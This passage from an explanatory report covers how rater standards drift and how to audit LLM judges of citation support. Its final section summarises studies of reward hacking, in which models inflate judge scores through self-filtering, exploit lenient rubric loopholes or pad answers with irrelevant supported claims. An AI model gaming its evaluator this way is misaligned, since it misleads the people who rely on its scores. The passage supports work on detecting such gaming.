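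Raters' criteria could easily change in a similar way when they check whether a source supports a claim. A rater might begin by requiring every number to match the source exactly, then decide that "about half" is acceptable for 48%. The new rule may well be better, because people can't easily foresee every case before reading real answers. Shankar and colleagues recommend letting people refine their criteria as they grade, and regrade earlier outputs when the criteria change. One developer suggested making everyone look at 20 or more examples first.

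The study was small, and each session lasted about an hour. It shows how people work out what they want, but not whether trained raters with settled guidelines gradually change how they judge over months. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria may never fully settle, because people adapt them to the outputs they see.

Later evidence shows that standards can shift over longer periods. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models, and included only models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes rating both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. The share also rose among votes from the same internet address, so new users don't explain all of the increase. In 2024, the stronger model's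 share of the votes that picked a winner stayed level, so people became harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better.

Voters may have asked harder questions in ways the researchers couldn't detect, since the data did not include the questions. Support raters should also drift less than these voters, because they work from a written rule and a passage. But a support verdict is still an absolute judgment, the type that drifted on Chatbot Arena.

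Individual raters can also be inconsistent without drifting in any direction. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Their ratings were only moderately consistent, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance. An AI system tuned to the earlier ratings then seemed to choose better ideas, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the change in how people rated the repeated idea.

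### Changing the rubric and the guidelines together

When Netflix's reviewers find a recurring problem, its writing experts revise the guidelines the human raters follow, and the team retunes the judges to match. Kong and colleagues write that one revision "updates both sides of the comparison at once". This keeps the judges and the raters working to the same rules, but it also means their agreement can't show whether the new rules are better.

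Suppose a team wants every detail of a claim to appear in the source. Its judge is too lenient about causes, so the judge and the raters often disagree. The team then changes both the rubric and the guidelines to allow "reasonable inferences". In this invented example, the raters and the judge label the same 200 stored claims before and after the change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that raters accept | 70% | 88% |
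| Claims that the judge accepts | 80% | 89% |
| Judge's agreement with raters' current labels | 85% | 95% |
| Judge's agreement with raters' original labels | 85% | At most 81% |

Both the judge and the raters have moved away from the original aim, but a team that looked only at their current agreement would think the judge had improved by 10 points. The support score has also risen by 9 points, although the answers have not changed.

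Relabelling old claims reveals the problem. The team mixes some stored claims into the weekly sample without marking them, hides their old labels, and asks the raters to follow the current guidelines. It then runs the judge on the same claims. The result helps to identify what has changed:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Raters give stored claims different labels from before | The human standard has changed |
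| The judge gives stored claims different verdicts from before | The judge's model or prompt has changed |
| Neither changes, but agreement falls on new claims | The answers have changed |

More than one of these can happen at once. A team can use Li's proposed anchor set for the judge's side of the comparison, but it needs new labels for the raters' side.

When raters label an item a second time, some labels will change even if their standard hasn't. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, two people each labelled 80 hidden repeats. One gave the same label to 61 of them and the other to 67. Ordinary inconsistency tends to make some labels stricter and others more lenient, so if most changes go the same way, the standard has probably moved. One of the two annotators also labelled 5.6% of recent items "annoying"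 in one batch and 10.0% in a batch labelled on other days, though the rate was steady within each batch. Repeats within a single session could miss such a jump, so raters should see each repeat on a different day from the original.

To decide whether a new standard is right, someone has to read the claims whose labels changed in relabelling and compare them with the original aim. If the team prefers the new standard, it should also relabel the old tuning examples so that the judge isn't tuned on conflicting standards.

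### Systems that learn to satisfy the judge

The judge can also change the answers it checks, because a system that uses its verdicts to improve may learn to exploit its mistakes. Giving a system several attempts can also let more bad answers through. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad messages, and a model writes four bad versions of the same message. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). Netflix allowed an original message and three revisions, so it was sensible to sample the revised messages separately.

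In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system filters its output with the same support judge that scores it. Their system writes cited reports. One version discarded sentences it found unsupported using the citation prompt from Auto-ARGUE, the automatic checker for TREC's RAGTIME track. On RAGTIME's 2025 task, this filter raised the share of citations that Auto-ARGUE rated as supported from 0.83 to 0.99. All the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99, so the measure was no longer useful for distinguishing them. In another 2025 track, where people judged support, the team's entries scored between 0.59 and 0.80.

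The two tracks had different questions and scoring rules, so the gap doesn't measure how much the filter inflated the score. Some of the improvement may also be real. When the researchers compared two reports on one topic, one researcher found the citations in the filtered report more faithful. People would have to label the same reports with and without the filter to measure how much support had improved.

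A judge can become less reliable when a model is trained on its verdicts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to write answers that met a list of criteria, while another model judged which criteria each answer met. They then checked the judge's decisions with three stronger judges. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge on medical questions, the scores it gave kept rising while the stronger judges' scores levelled off. Early in training, the three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited, and by the end they unanimously rejected 65%.

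A better training judge, GPT-OSS 120B, reduced the problem, but the stronger judges still rejected 15% to 21% of its new credits on medical questions, with no upward trend. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited criteria about two to four times as often as GPT-OSS 120B. During training, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS 120B. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers can therefore understate how often it will be wrong once a model is trained on its verdicts.

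The training judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. These mistakes were similar to those of support judges, although the criteria did not concern source support.

Some rubrics for support have similar loopholes. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a research agent trained partly on scores from a judge of citation support. The judge's prompt counts a claim as "fully supported" if "most information" in it is in the source, so an agent could earn full credit for a claim with a small invented detail.

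A model can also raise its support score without making any unsupported claims, by adding facts that nobody asked for. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trains a model on a reward that includes this term:

Supported claims / (all claims + 1)

An answer with five supported claims out of ten scores 0.45. Adding ten irrelevant but supported claims raises its score to 0.71. The full reward includes a separate check of quality and relevance to discourage such padding.

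Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this method and four others in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They found that the reward did rise with the number of irrelevant claims, and that 36% of the biographies written by the trained model contained such claims. But the share was at least as high for the other methods that produced long answers, so it isn't clear that the reward caused the padding. On a common set of tests, none of the five methods was clearly better than the untrained model, apart from one small gain and one result caused by extremely short answers. The researchers trained the model for only a tenth as long as in the original study, so longer training might have produced larger gains or more padding.

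As with other changes in the answers, only fresh human labels can reveal that a system has learned to satisfy the judge. Labels for claims the judge accepted are the most useful, because that is where such a system's errors will be. The team should keep these labels out of the system's training data and ask raters whether each claim is relevant as well as whether the source supports it.
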